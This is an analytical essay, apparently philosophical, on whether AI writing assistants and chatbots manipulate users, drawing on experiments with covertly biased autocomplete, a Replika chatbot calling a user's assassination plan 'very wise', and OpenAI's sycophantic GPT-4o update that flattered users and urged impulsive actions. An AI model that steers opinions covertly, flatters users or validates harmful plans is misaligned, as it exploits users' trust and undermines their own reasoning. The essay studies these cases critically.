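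Inga's sentence is more like an idea than a memory, since she had never thought it before. Ideas often occur to people unprompted, and people usually ask whether an idea is good, not where it came from. Mor Naaman, who has run several experiments on writing with AI, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that writing this way feels like "expressing my own thoughts with some aid". But Inga's own ideas usually draw on things she has seen, read or cared about, while the suggestion draws on a language model's training text and any instructions that the provider or somebody else has added.

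Judged by where it comes from, then, the suggestion is more like being told something. But when a colleague tells Inga that tests are fair, she knows whose opinion it is, can ask for his reasons, and can hold it against him if he turns out to be wrong. She is much less likely to do any of this when grey text finishes her sentence.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". But they think a person and a language model can together produce an in-between kind of agency, which they call "midtended". This is closer to forming an intention than to using a tool to carry one out. Inga's assistant contributes while she is still deciding what to say, unlike a calculator, which helps someone who has already decided what to work out.

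If someone has biased Inga's assistant, then on the embedded view that person is influencing her thinking from outside, at a well-chosen moment. On the extended view, if writing with the assistant is a single process of thought, that person changed how her mind works before any suggestion appeared. Either view still needs an account of how a biased suggestion differs from a helpful one.

### Why uncritical acceptance is not enough

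A suggestion doesn't manipulate Inga just because she accepts it without thinking. She accepts her spelling checker's correction of "recieve" in the same way, and she relies on her memory that the museum is on 53rd Street without checking it. Neither is manipulation. Defenders of the extended mind say a tool can hold a person's beliefs only if that person automatically endorses the information in it. If unthinking acceptance were enough for manipulation, every such tool would manipulate its owner.

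Automatic endorsement explains how a user comes to accept a bad suggestion, but not what makes the suggestion bad. Four other criteria could plausibly distinguish the spelling checker from the biased assistant. An unexamined suggestion might be innocent if the user had good reason to choose its source, if the user and tool together remain sensitive to reasons, if the suggestion serves the user's aims, or if the user would keep the resulting belief after learning how it arose. A good criterion should allow memory and the spelling checker but rule out an assistant that someone has deliberately biased. Researchers have built and tested such assistants.

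### Experiments with biased writing assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3. Hidden instructions steered it towards either praising or criticising social media. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion began to appear letter by letter, and the writer could accept as many of its words as they liked.

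Independent judges then labelled the sentences. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as those who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from its suggestions. The effect was also smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

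Their opinions changed less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. Most people in both groups did not think it had affected their argument.

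In this experiment, the people who wrote alone saw no arguments, so the others may simply have learned something from the suggestions, which would be close to rational persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the bias, because good arguments should win people over gradually and the bias was there from participants' first sentences. They also had no reliable measure of what participants thought beforehand.

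Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues dealt with both problems in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The suggestions also moved people more than the list did, so the information in the arguments can't be the whole explanation.

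About 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their attitudes shifted too. This suggests that reading a suggestion can be enough to shift a person's attitudes, though the comparison is less reliable than the others because people chose whether to accept anything.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, some of them with biased suggestions from GPT-4. The opinions of people who had the assistant shifted towards the position it favoured, while the opinions of people without it did not change. Most users again described the assistant as reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

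The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci was surprised, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. According to *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), warning people about an influence can prompt them to argue back, but telling them that AI produced something often changes their opinion of it more readily than what they select or share.

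One possible explanation is that a warning prepares people to reject false claims, and many of the suggestions were not false. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with interviews of 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. Each session was played back so that participants could say what they had been thinking. Many had begun to form a thought when a suggestion interrupted it, and they started considering whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out their own view. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence".

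One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Some participants came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted suggestions without reading them to the end. One of them had read only about four sentences properly before doing this. Two participants who disagreed with the suggestions argued against them, and so still wrote about topics they had introduced.

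Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people with an assistant took 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. If someone saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about four times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had typed. Someone already writing about addiction would tend to get suggestions about addiction. The assistants still seem to have influenced what people wrote about, since the researchers assigned the favourable and critical versions at random and the two groups' topics differed in the expected directions.

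Nobody yet knows why attitudes shift. Williams-Ceci mentions three possibilities: people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) investigates how AI help changes the way writers and their views come across to readers. If people do infer their opinions from their own text, writers would be among the readers who get the wrong impression of their views.

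The experiments measured attitudes only shortly after participants wrote, and the models were much weaker than today's. The models' biases were also deliberate and strong. An ordinary assistant with a slight bias might influence each person less, but it would reach far more people, and they would use it for years.

Naaman calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That is clearly right if manipulation is hidden influence. It is less clear on Noggle's account, because the researchers were not trying to give anyone a belief they themselves thought false. A company that did the same thing to win votes, without caring whether users saw any reason to change their minds, would closely fit Klenk's description of careless influence.

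### A well-chosen source

*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes Theodore, who wants to save for retirement but doesn't want to learn about investing. He leaves most of the decisions to a trusted financial adviser, human or AI. Erler and Müller think it implausible that he deserves criticism for this. Theodore used his judgement when he chose the adviser, so he doesn't need to judge every recommendation himself.

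This explains why it is fine to trust a good spelling checker, but not why it is fine to trust memory, which nobody chose. It also misses a source that becomes untrustworthy after it is chosen. Suppose Theodore's adviser starts recommending funds because they pay the adviser a commission. Most accounts of manipulation would now say that the adviser is manipulating Theodore, even though he chose the adviser carefully. His care shows that he chose sensibly, but not that the adviser is honest. Erler and Müller themselves mention that a company might program an AI adviser to nudge users towards what benefits the company or its partners.

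People also choose a source for particular purposes. Erler and Müller are more worried about someone who defers to an AI adviser on serious moral questions and can defend the resulting choices only by repeating its output. They think this person has failed to develop an important part of themselves. Inga's case is milder, but turning on the assistant to save typing would not mean she had chosen it as a source of opinions about schools. She may not have chosen it at all, since Google and Microsoft build such assistants into their word processors.

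### Betrayal by a trusted tool

Theodore would probably feel worse about his adviser than about a stranger who gave him a bad tip. C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) helps explain why, and its account applies to tools as well as people. Most philosophers think that trust involves something like confidence in another person's goodwill. Nguyen describes another kind, in which a person relies on something and stops asking whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts a rope in this way climbs without wondering whether it will hold. People can trust a search engine or an online calendar in the same way, and they have to trust many things like this because nobody has time to question everything.

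On Nguyen's account, people who trust a thing in this way are trying to make it part of their own agency, so that it works for them much as their own faculties do. That is why they can feel betrayed by a phone, as they might by their own memory. If a stranger gives Otto the wrong address, Otto can consider whether to believe him, and if he is misled, he has one false belief and a reason to be warier of strangers. But Otto has deliberately stopped questioning what a trusted assistant tells him. If he discovers that it gave him the wrong address, he also has to wonder what else he accepted in the same way, and he may have no way to tell which beliefs those are.

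A defender of the embedded view can agree that Otto relied on the tool as he relies on his memory, and that this reliance made the tool's failure especially damaging, without accepting that the tool is literally part of his mind.

But a betrayal in Nguyen's sense need not involve manipulation. A rope that snaps because of a hidden flaw betrays the climber, even though nobody has manipulated her. Somebody who frayed the rope because they knew she had stopped checking it would be exploiting her trust. Nguyen's account explains why exploiting that kind of trust is worse than an ordinary lie, but we still need a way to tell which suggestions exploit it. Nguyen also warns against "agential gullibility", which is bringing outside things into one's agency too hastily. Accepting half-read suggestions after four sentences looks like a good example.

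### Whether user and tool respond to reasons

Inga relies on her memory without checking it when she sets off for the museum, but her memory responds to the facts. If she had walked past the museum on 51st Street last week, she would remember it being there. A spelling checker also responds to the facts, since its suggestions depend on how words are spelled. So perhaps an unexamined suggestion is innocent if the user and the tool together respond to reasons in the same way.

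A biased assistant seems to fail this test, since it would have praised standardised tests whatever the research on them showed. But Inga is also part of the combined system, and she can reject its suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. A provider could therefore argue that the user supplies the sensitivity to reasons that the tool lacks.

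Inga judges suggestions one at a time, which is a problem when the assistant's selection is biased. Suppose there are ten good points in favour of standardised tests and ten against, and the assistant suggests only those in favour. Inga considers each one, sees that it is true, and accepts it. Each of those beliefs responds to reasons, but her verdict on testing hardly does, because she has weighed ten points on one side against the two or three she happened to think of on the other. If the assistant had been biased the other way, she would have accepted ten equally true points and reached the opposite verdict. The test therefore has to apply to her verdict as well as to the beliefs that support it. It then counts the biased assistant as manipulative but not memory or the spelling checker, and none of the other three answers gets all three cases right.

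A friend who is passionately in favour of testing would also give Inga only the points on one side, and most people would call that persuasion. Participants whom the researchers warned in advance about the assistant's bias shifted their attitudes just as much as the others. So the friend's case may not be different just because Inga knows where her friend stands and can allow for it. Either one-sided friends are more of a problem than people suppose, or it matters that the assistant's points arrive while Inga is forming her own sentence. The weaker effect of the list gives some support to the second explanation.

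It also matters here whether the assistant counts as part of the user's mind. Douglas's neuroscientist interferes with a mind even if she installs only true beliefs, because the person's own judgement plays no part. Suppose an assistant checks its facts carefully and Inga accepts its suggestions without thinking. If the assistant is part of her mind, its checking is hers, and she has responded to the facts herself. On the embedded view, she relied on the assistant's checking and needs a good reason for doing so. The embedded view therefore has to combine this answer with the one about choosing a source well. Testing a real assistant's sensitivity to reasons is a separate, practical problem.

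### Whose aims the suggestion serves

Clowes and colleagues see little wrong with a company quietly correcting an app that people use for facts, because the correction gives users what they wanted from the app. By this reasoning, a suggestion seems innocent if it serves the recipient's aims, but suspect if it serves someone else's at the recipient's expense.

But people's aims conflict and change. The extender that keeps offering takeaway meals to a dieter serves the aims that her past behaviour reveals and frustrates the one she has just adopted. Giving priority to stated aims would settle that case in favour of the diet. It would not help much with writing, because people often write to find out what they think. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed noticed having moved away from an "original neutral stance" and was comfortable with that. The suggestions had served this person's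 aim of producing a good essay, but they could not have served the person's opinion on whether social media does more good than harm, because the person had not yet settled on one.

A suggestion can also manipulate someone while serving her aims, as when Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner. And an honest mistake can frustrate a user's aims without being manipulation. Whether a suggestion served the user's aims is therefore a good guide to how much harm it did, but a poor guide to whether it was manipulation.

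### Keeping the belief after learning how it arose

Perhaps a belief is free of manipulation if the person would keep it after finding out where it came from. Othello would stop believing Desdemona was guilty if he learned how Iago had arranged the evidence. Inga would not go back to "recieve" if she learned that her spelling checker had corrected it, and she wouldn't doubt the museum's address if reminded that she learned it from a guidebook. The test is attractive partly because people can apply it to themselves.

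In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, participants who learned about the assistant's bias after writing kept their new attitudes. That is not enough to conclude, by this test, that nobody had manipulated them. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Someone can learn that the suggestions were biased without accepting that her own opinion came from them, and until she accepts that, she has not learned how her opinion arose.

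The replays that Bhat and colleagues used came closer to a fair test. The participant who had meant to write about the benefits of social media watched the session again, acknowledged that the suggestions had been "geared towards" its harms, and still thought those harms were real. This could be a sensible response, because people can learn true and important things from a biased source, and resentment is not a good reason to disregard them. But we would also expect this response from someone whose sense of what matters had shifted and who was using that new sense to judge the shift.

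That problem is hard to avoid because people have to review an influence with the mind it has already changed. Paul, whose values scientists replaced while he slept, approves of his new values wholeheartedly. The more thoroughly an influence changes someone, the more easily it will pass the test. If people would drop a belief after learning how they acquired it, that is good evidence that something was wrong with the process, but keeping the belief is much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong. The test works better for Otto's belief about the museum, which he can check against a map the intruder never touched, than for an opinion about the death penalty, which has no such independent check.

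### Distributed delusions

The hardest case for all of these answers is one in which nobody chose the bias, as somebody had in the writing experiments. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, as Osler recounts in *Hallucinating with AI*, he had discussed his plans with "Sarai", a companion chatbot on the app Replika. Chail believed that he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from the *Star Wars* films. When he told the chatbot this, it replied that it was impressed, and when he told it about the plan, it replied, "That's very wise". An assessment after his arrest found that he was suffering from psychosis, and a court later sentenced him for treason.

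Osler calls this a *distributed delusion*, a false belief that spans a person and an AI system and develops through their exchanges. The falsehood started with Chail, whereas LLM-Otto went looking for the Yankee Museum because of a falsehood from his chatbot. Chail's chatbot confirmed his belief and helped him elaborate it. Osler thinks the chatbot was both a tool for working out his plans, as a diary might have been, and a companion whose agreement made a private belief feel shared. A diary couldn't have given him that agreement, and a human friend would probably have shown alarm instead.

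Psychiatrists have long observed that people with delusions often do not act on them. Osler wonders whether the chatbot's confirmation helped turn Chail's belief into action, but presents this as speculation, and one case could not establish it.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale to people who are not ill. Osler gives the example of asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to recover a huge inheritance that one's mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and gives practical advice, such as talking to her or hiring a lawyer. Someone who describes a break-up or a family argument from one side may get similar support. Better fact-checking would not help much, because the chatbot usually has only the user's account to go on.

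Chail chose his chatbot, and it helped him with the aims he told it about. He might well have kept his belief after learning how the chatbot produced its encouragement, because delusions typically survive clear evidence against them. So three of the four tests don't count the exchange as manipulation. The fourth, reasons-sensitivity, gives a better answer, because the chatbot's replies depended on what Chail typed and apparently not at all on whether it was true, and he was in no state to correct for that.

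But failing that test doesn't show that anyone manipulated Chail. His delusion would have failed it without the chatbot, and illness alone doesn't make someone a victim of manipulation. On Noggle's account there was no manipulation, since nobody was trying to make him believe anything false. The case for manipulation is strongest on Klenk's account. If a company makes its chatbot agreeable because that keeps people talking, and doesn't care whether users end up with good reasons for their beliefs, its influence is careless in Klenk's sense. Osler suspects that companies will be reluctant to discourage these intimate conversations, because they build the attachment that brings users back. Even so, the carelessness would lie in a general policy towards millions of users, and the company didn't mean to convince any of them of anything in particular.

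Osler allows that readers can reject the idea of distributed thinking and still accept that such exchanges can damage a person's grip on reality. But whether they accept the idea affects how they describe Chail's relation to the chatbot. On the embedded view, the chatbot was outside him and fed his delusion, so it is natural to ask who was responsible for the chatbot. If the chatbot was part of his thinking, its encouragement was partly his own, and saying that it manipulated him is no easier than saying that his memory did. Any complaint would then have to be against the people who designed and ran that part of his mind.

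## The provider's continuing control, updates and consent

The provider of an AI assistant can change it for all its users at any time, or withdraw it, whereas the shop that sold Otto his notebook can't change what he has written in it. This makes it harder to say who is influencing whom. Persuasion needs two parties, one who offers reasons and one who weighs them. Inga's memory can't persuade her because it is part of her, and on the extended view the same is true of an assistant that meets the conditions. Anyone who thinks the user of such an assistant has been manipulated has to identify another party or explain why manipulation doesn't need one.

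### Finding the other party

Like an intruder who plants a note in an assistant, the provider is clearly a separate party from the user. It trains the model, writes the model's hidden instructions and decides when to replace it.

An advertiser acts through the provider. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) gives the example of a cooking assistant that mentions a brand of appliance without disclosing sponsorship. The advertiser wants the sale, the provider wants the fee, and neither has to care whether the appliance is good. OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026).

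A user can ignore a clearly labelled advertisement, such as Carter's holograms. When sponsorship is undisclosed, she sees it as the assistant's own advice, which she may have stopped questioning. On the embedded view, she has an adviser who takes bribes, like Theodore's. On the extended view, someone has bought a step in her own thinking, and she can complain only about the buyer and the seller.

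Users can also manipulate themselves. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, people can give ChatGPT standing instructions about how to behave. Suppose a nervous writer tells her assistant to praise everything she shows it, forgets the instruction, and a year later believes that she is a fine novelist. On Noggle's account, she may have manipulated her later self if she meant to create a belief that she thought was false. She has little to complain about, though, since she chose the arrangement. Setting goals in a fitness app, which Clowes and colleagues describe as a way of shaping oneself, is even harder to object to, because the user knows what the app is for each time she looks at it.

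The AI is the remaining candidate for manipulator. On the embedded view, it is separate from the user, so it could qualify if software can manipulate anyone.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

AI researchers disagree about how to define manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, counts strategic, covert influence towards "the manipulator's predefined goals" as manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires that the influence deliberately bypass or weaken a person's ability to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) focuses instead on how the influence works, defining manipulation as shaping people's beliefs, emotions or decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they make judgements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a goal and the target's lack of full awareness,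 and says that researchers dispute where legitimate influence ends.

Requiring an intention for manipulation rules out accidents, such as a month of rain that changes someone's plans. It also means there is someone to blame. But the requirement fits software badly. If a chatbot gave Othello the same hints as Iago, without anyone having planned them, Othello's reasoning would go wrong in the same way and he would still kill Desdemona.

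One could reply that the chatbot does have the intention. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says flattering AI models "single-mindedly" pursue human approval, which sounds like an aim. Philosophers dispute whether language models have aims, but we may not need to settle this. A cuckoo chick presumably has no plan to deceive the reed warblers that feed it. Its begging call exists because similar calls got earlier cuckoos fed. Similarly, if a company trains a model on its users' approval, pleasing replies become more common because they please. We could then call an influence manipulative if it exists because it moves people, whether or not it gives them reasons. Rain doesn't meet this definition, but the chatbot's hints do if training favoured them because they worked.

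This proposal resembles Klenk's careless influence, but it doesn't require anyone to choose the method. It has the same problem with the interview suit. It also doesn't settle whom to blame, since nobody blames a cuckoo. With an assistant, though, a company decided what to reward.

### An extended person or a pair

Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the tool's lack of autonomy "crucial" to the difference between an extended person, A[E], and a cooperating pair, A + E. In their example, someone who knows a little of both languages uses a translation program interactively, learning where it fails and correcting results that make no sense. She may translate much better than she or the program could alone. They count this as extension because she directs the work throughout.

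By this test, an assistant that plans a trip, books the hotels and decides when to consult the user is her partner rather than an extension of her, however much she trusts it. If it manipulates her, one party is manipulating another, as in ordinary manipulation. An hour later, the same assistant may be extending her thinking by finishing her sentences while she directs the writing. The distinction therefore has to depend on how she is using the assistant at the time.

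The requirement that an extender not be autonomous is also less clear than it looks. Hernández-Orallo and Vold allow that a parent can extend a child, and parents are autonomous. They may mean only that an extender has no independent say in the task at hand. In that case, an assistant that can act alone could still extend a user whose lead it follows. Telakivi and colleagues take the stricter view that an extended agent's action isn't collaboration, because the extender is not autonomous.

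A third notation, A ← E, stands for a person whom the system replaces or overrides. Someone who accepts suggestions without reading them in full may be closer to this than to A[E], because she is hardly directing anything. Even a user who directs each task has only partial control of her assistant, since its provider can change it overnight.

### The consent rule

Vold and Hernández-Orallo argue that because an extender is part of someone's mind, there should be "no updates, discontinuations or access to the data" by its manufacturer without informed consent. They say that, on a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, we should compare modifying an extender to modifying a brain.

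They propose this rule for tools that support mental health. One example is Helen, an 80-year-old with Alzheimer's disease whose glasses label objects and recognise her family's faces. Another is her ten-year-old grandson Lewis, who uses a device that helps him concentrate. Helen may be unable to give informed consent to a software update, and Lewis is too young to give it alone. In both cases, the rule would in practice shift some power from the manufacturer to relatives or doctors.

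The comparison with the brain works better for updates than for withdrawal. A provider can obey a rule against altering a tool by leaving it alone, but to obey a rule against withdrawing an online service, it must keep running the service, perhaps forever. Clowes and colleagues imagine a company that tests a memory app on people with Alzheimer's disease, who come to depend on it. The company then redesigns the app in a way that could help millions, and can no longer afford to maintain the prototype. A strict rule of rights would forbid the change, while weighing costs and benefits might mean sacrificing the first users. The strict rule is better for those users, but a company that runs out of money can't follow it.

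Some updates are also hard to refuse. An app that depends on other online services has to change when they do, and may stop working for anyone who rejects the new version. A user who refuses a security fix leaves her assistant open to intruders.

A provider would also have difficulty knowing whom to ask for consent. The rule protects people whose assistant is part of their minds, and the provider could identify them only by studying how closely each person relies on the assistant. Clowes and colleagues raise this problem for a rule against reading other people's extended minds, which would encourage the surveillance it was meant to prevent. A provider can avoid the problem by treating all its users alike.

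### A silent correction

Clowes and colleagues use the example of an app that shows its user facts about women's basketball to test whether consent is needed. The manufacturer finds a fault that produces wrong answers in some situations, and fixes it without telling anyone. On the extended view, the manufacturer has replaced some of the user's false beliefs with true ones. Clowes and colleagues suggest that failing to fix the fault might be as objectionable as malicious tampering.

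They also doubt that telling the user would help. She would hardly object, and a company that has to contact its users needs to know who they are, which reduces their privacy. But the app could show a notice to whoever opens it next without identifying them to the company.

The user also has a reason to want the notice. Suppose the app gave her the wrong score for a final, and she repeated it in an article last month. Fixing the app doesn't correct the article or any conclusions she drew from the score and now remembers without the app. If nobody tells her about the fault, she has no reason to check them. So the manufacturer may not need her consent to each correction, but it should tell her what it corrected.

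The example is also unusually easy because a basketball score is either right or wrong. A provider might also call a change to its assistant's views on the death penalty a correction, and many users would want a say in that change.

### The flattering update

In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, had effects OpenAI had not foreseen, including making the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. One of them, in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the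 ChatGPT version)*, complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and called it manipulation.

OpenAI trains its models by scoring their replies with several reward signals and making high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

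The update did well in the standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test specifically tracked flattery, and OpenAI relied on the users' reactions. These were poor evidence, because how much people like a flattering model mostly reflects how well it flatters them. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

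Nobody could have given informed consent to this change, because nobody had the information. Users could at most have accepted the risk, as volunteers in a drug trial do when the side effects are not fully known. OpenAI later said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users test a model before its release. This gives those users a choice, but everyone else still receives the finished update without being asked.

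OpenAI also broke the consent rule when it reversed the update, because some users had liked the new version and it didn't ask them before taking it away. Under a strict rule, any of them could have refused and kept an assistant that encouraged their worst impulses. Some of OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users might also have come to harm while it waited for their answers. A defender of the rule might say that a surgeon also needs the patient's consent to correct a mistake, but a surgeon has only one patient to ask.

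### Consent to each change, or to a kind of change

Asking users to approve every change would also wear them out, and people who get constant requests for permission tend to agree without reading them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each of which could combine many small adjustments. Even careful users would have had good reason to accept each part of the April update, because each part looked beneficial and the trouble seems to have come from the combination.

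A provider could instead ask users once, in advance, to consent to a kind of change. The basketball fan could agree to corrections of fact, and almost anyone could agree to security fixes. This would be much less work for users and would handle the silent correction well.

The kinds of change a user consents to in advance are hard to describe. OpenAI meant the April update to make the model's personality "feel more intuitive and effective", so someone who had already agreed to improvements in the assistant's manner would have agreed to this one. Similarly, someone who accepts advertisements in return for a free service has agreed to see them, but probably not to let an advertiser's payments affect the assistant's recommendations.

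It would be better to classify changes by their effect on the user's thinking than by the provider's aim. Correcting a score affects one belief, which she can check elsewhere. Making an assistant quicker to agree with her may affect her view of anything she discusses with it, and she may only notice that her ideas seem to be getting better. Advance consent seems enough for the first kind of change, but for the second she also needs to know about the change and be able to return to the old version, at least for a while. Providers will sometimes misjudge which kind of change they are making, as OpenAI did, so being able to go back may protect users more than any terms they agreed to. An exception for old versions that turn out to be dangerous seems unavoidable.

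OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. That would have helped in April, although the company didn't yet know about the limitation that mattered.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work and other practical tasks. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and asked to be able to choose the earlier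 model again.

The way OpenAI made the change seems to have mattered as well. Of the posts with words like "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent also used the language of rights, choice or consent, compared with about 15 per cent of the others. Only 31 posts used such words, so Lai treats this result as suggestive.

These reactions only partly fit the extended view. Users who grieved for GPT-4o as a friend were describing someone separate from themselves. The view better fits people who had built their work around the model. One of them, who used it as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice a huge blow. This user resembles Anna, an architect in an example that Clowes and colleagues discuss. Anna thinks through her designs with a drawing program, and might have to reassess her own abilities if somebody radically changed it.

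In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, describes this as a further source of the protests. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that newer models now offered more of the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* gives an estimate of 800,000 people for that share. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions. OpenAI said that users' feedback had shaped newer models, including GPT-5.1. It withdrew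 GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT too, on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Users made a specific demand in 27,560 of the posts. In 46 per cent of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about 20 per cent they wanted more control over model choice and changes, including the freedom to refuse a switch, and in 12 per cent they wanted fair notice or an adequate replacement. They asked for compensation or similar redress in only 1 per cent. Wu has not yet checked the classification of demands against human judgement, so the percentages are rough. They also reflect only the views of users who cared enough to post.

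If users' consent matters, so does their refusal. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model designed for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Their refusal would then be partly a product of the model, much as Paul's approval of his new values was a product of the implant. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* objects that observers treated these users' complaints as symptoms of dependence rather than as testimony about a loss. Each view may be right about different people. A complaint that the new model is worse at a job can be tested without asking how anyone feels about the old one. Even a refusal that comes from attachment is evidence of what that person will lose if the model is withdrawn.

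A veto would still go too far, because one determined user could force OpenAI to run GPT-4o forever. Lai suggests more modest measures, such as archives, optional access to old models, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

### Which steps were manipulation

The table applies several accounts to what OpenAI did. The last row concerns mental interference, not manipulation.

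| Account | Flattering update | Its reversal | Switching models mid-conversation | Withdrawing GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, for users who didn't notice | No, once announced | Yes, if users can't easily tell | No |
| Trickery (Noggle) | No | No | No, unless meant to pass one model off as another | No |
| Exploiting weak judgement, intended or not | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
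| Careless influence (Klenk) | Probably | No | Depends on why OpenAI switches | No |
| Mental interference (Douglas) | Yes, if the assistant is part of the user's mind; otherwise doubtful | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

The accounts differ most on the flattering update. On Noggle's account, it wasn't manipulation, because OpenAI wasn't trying to give anyone a false belief. It probably was manipulation on Klenk's account, because OpenAI rewarded replies for pleasing people and then released the update because people were pleased. This is uncertain because OpenAI also rewarded replies for being correct and helpful, so it cared to some extent whether users got good reasons.

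The withdrawal doesn't count as manipulation under any of the accounts, because OpenAI acted openly and removed an option without interfering with how anyone decided. The users who said OpenAI had forced them to switch were describing something closer to coercion, although the company didn't threaten them.

If the assistant is part of the user's mind, the update and its reversal both fall under Douglas's category of interference, because OpenAI made both changes without the user's judgement playing any part. Most people would say that only the update was a mistake. To explain why, we have to look at what each change did to users, which we can't learn from the category alone.

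### Janet's biased tool

The extended view also affects who is responsible for what a user does with an assistant. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies so closely on an AI system to assess candidates that it counts as part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. On the embedded view, they say, we focus on the developer, because Janet was using an opaque tool. On the extended view, the bias was in her own thinking, and people are usually held responsible for the decisions their minds produce. Similarly, we credit Anna's designs to her rather than to the company that made her drawing program.

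The contrast between the embedded and extended views is less sharp than this suggests. The embedded view doesn't excuse Janet if she never looked at whom the system was rejecting, and the extended view doesn't excuse the developer. If a surgeon secretly altered Janet's brain to make her prejudiced, we would still blame the surgeon, even though her decisions would come from her own mind. Anna deserves credit partly because she controls and coordinates her work with the program, whereas Janet may do little more than read a score.

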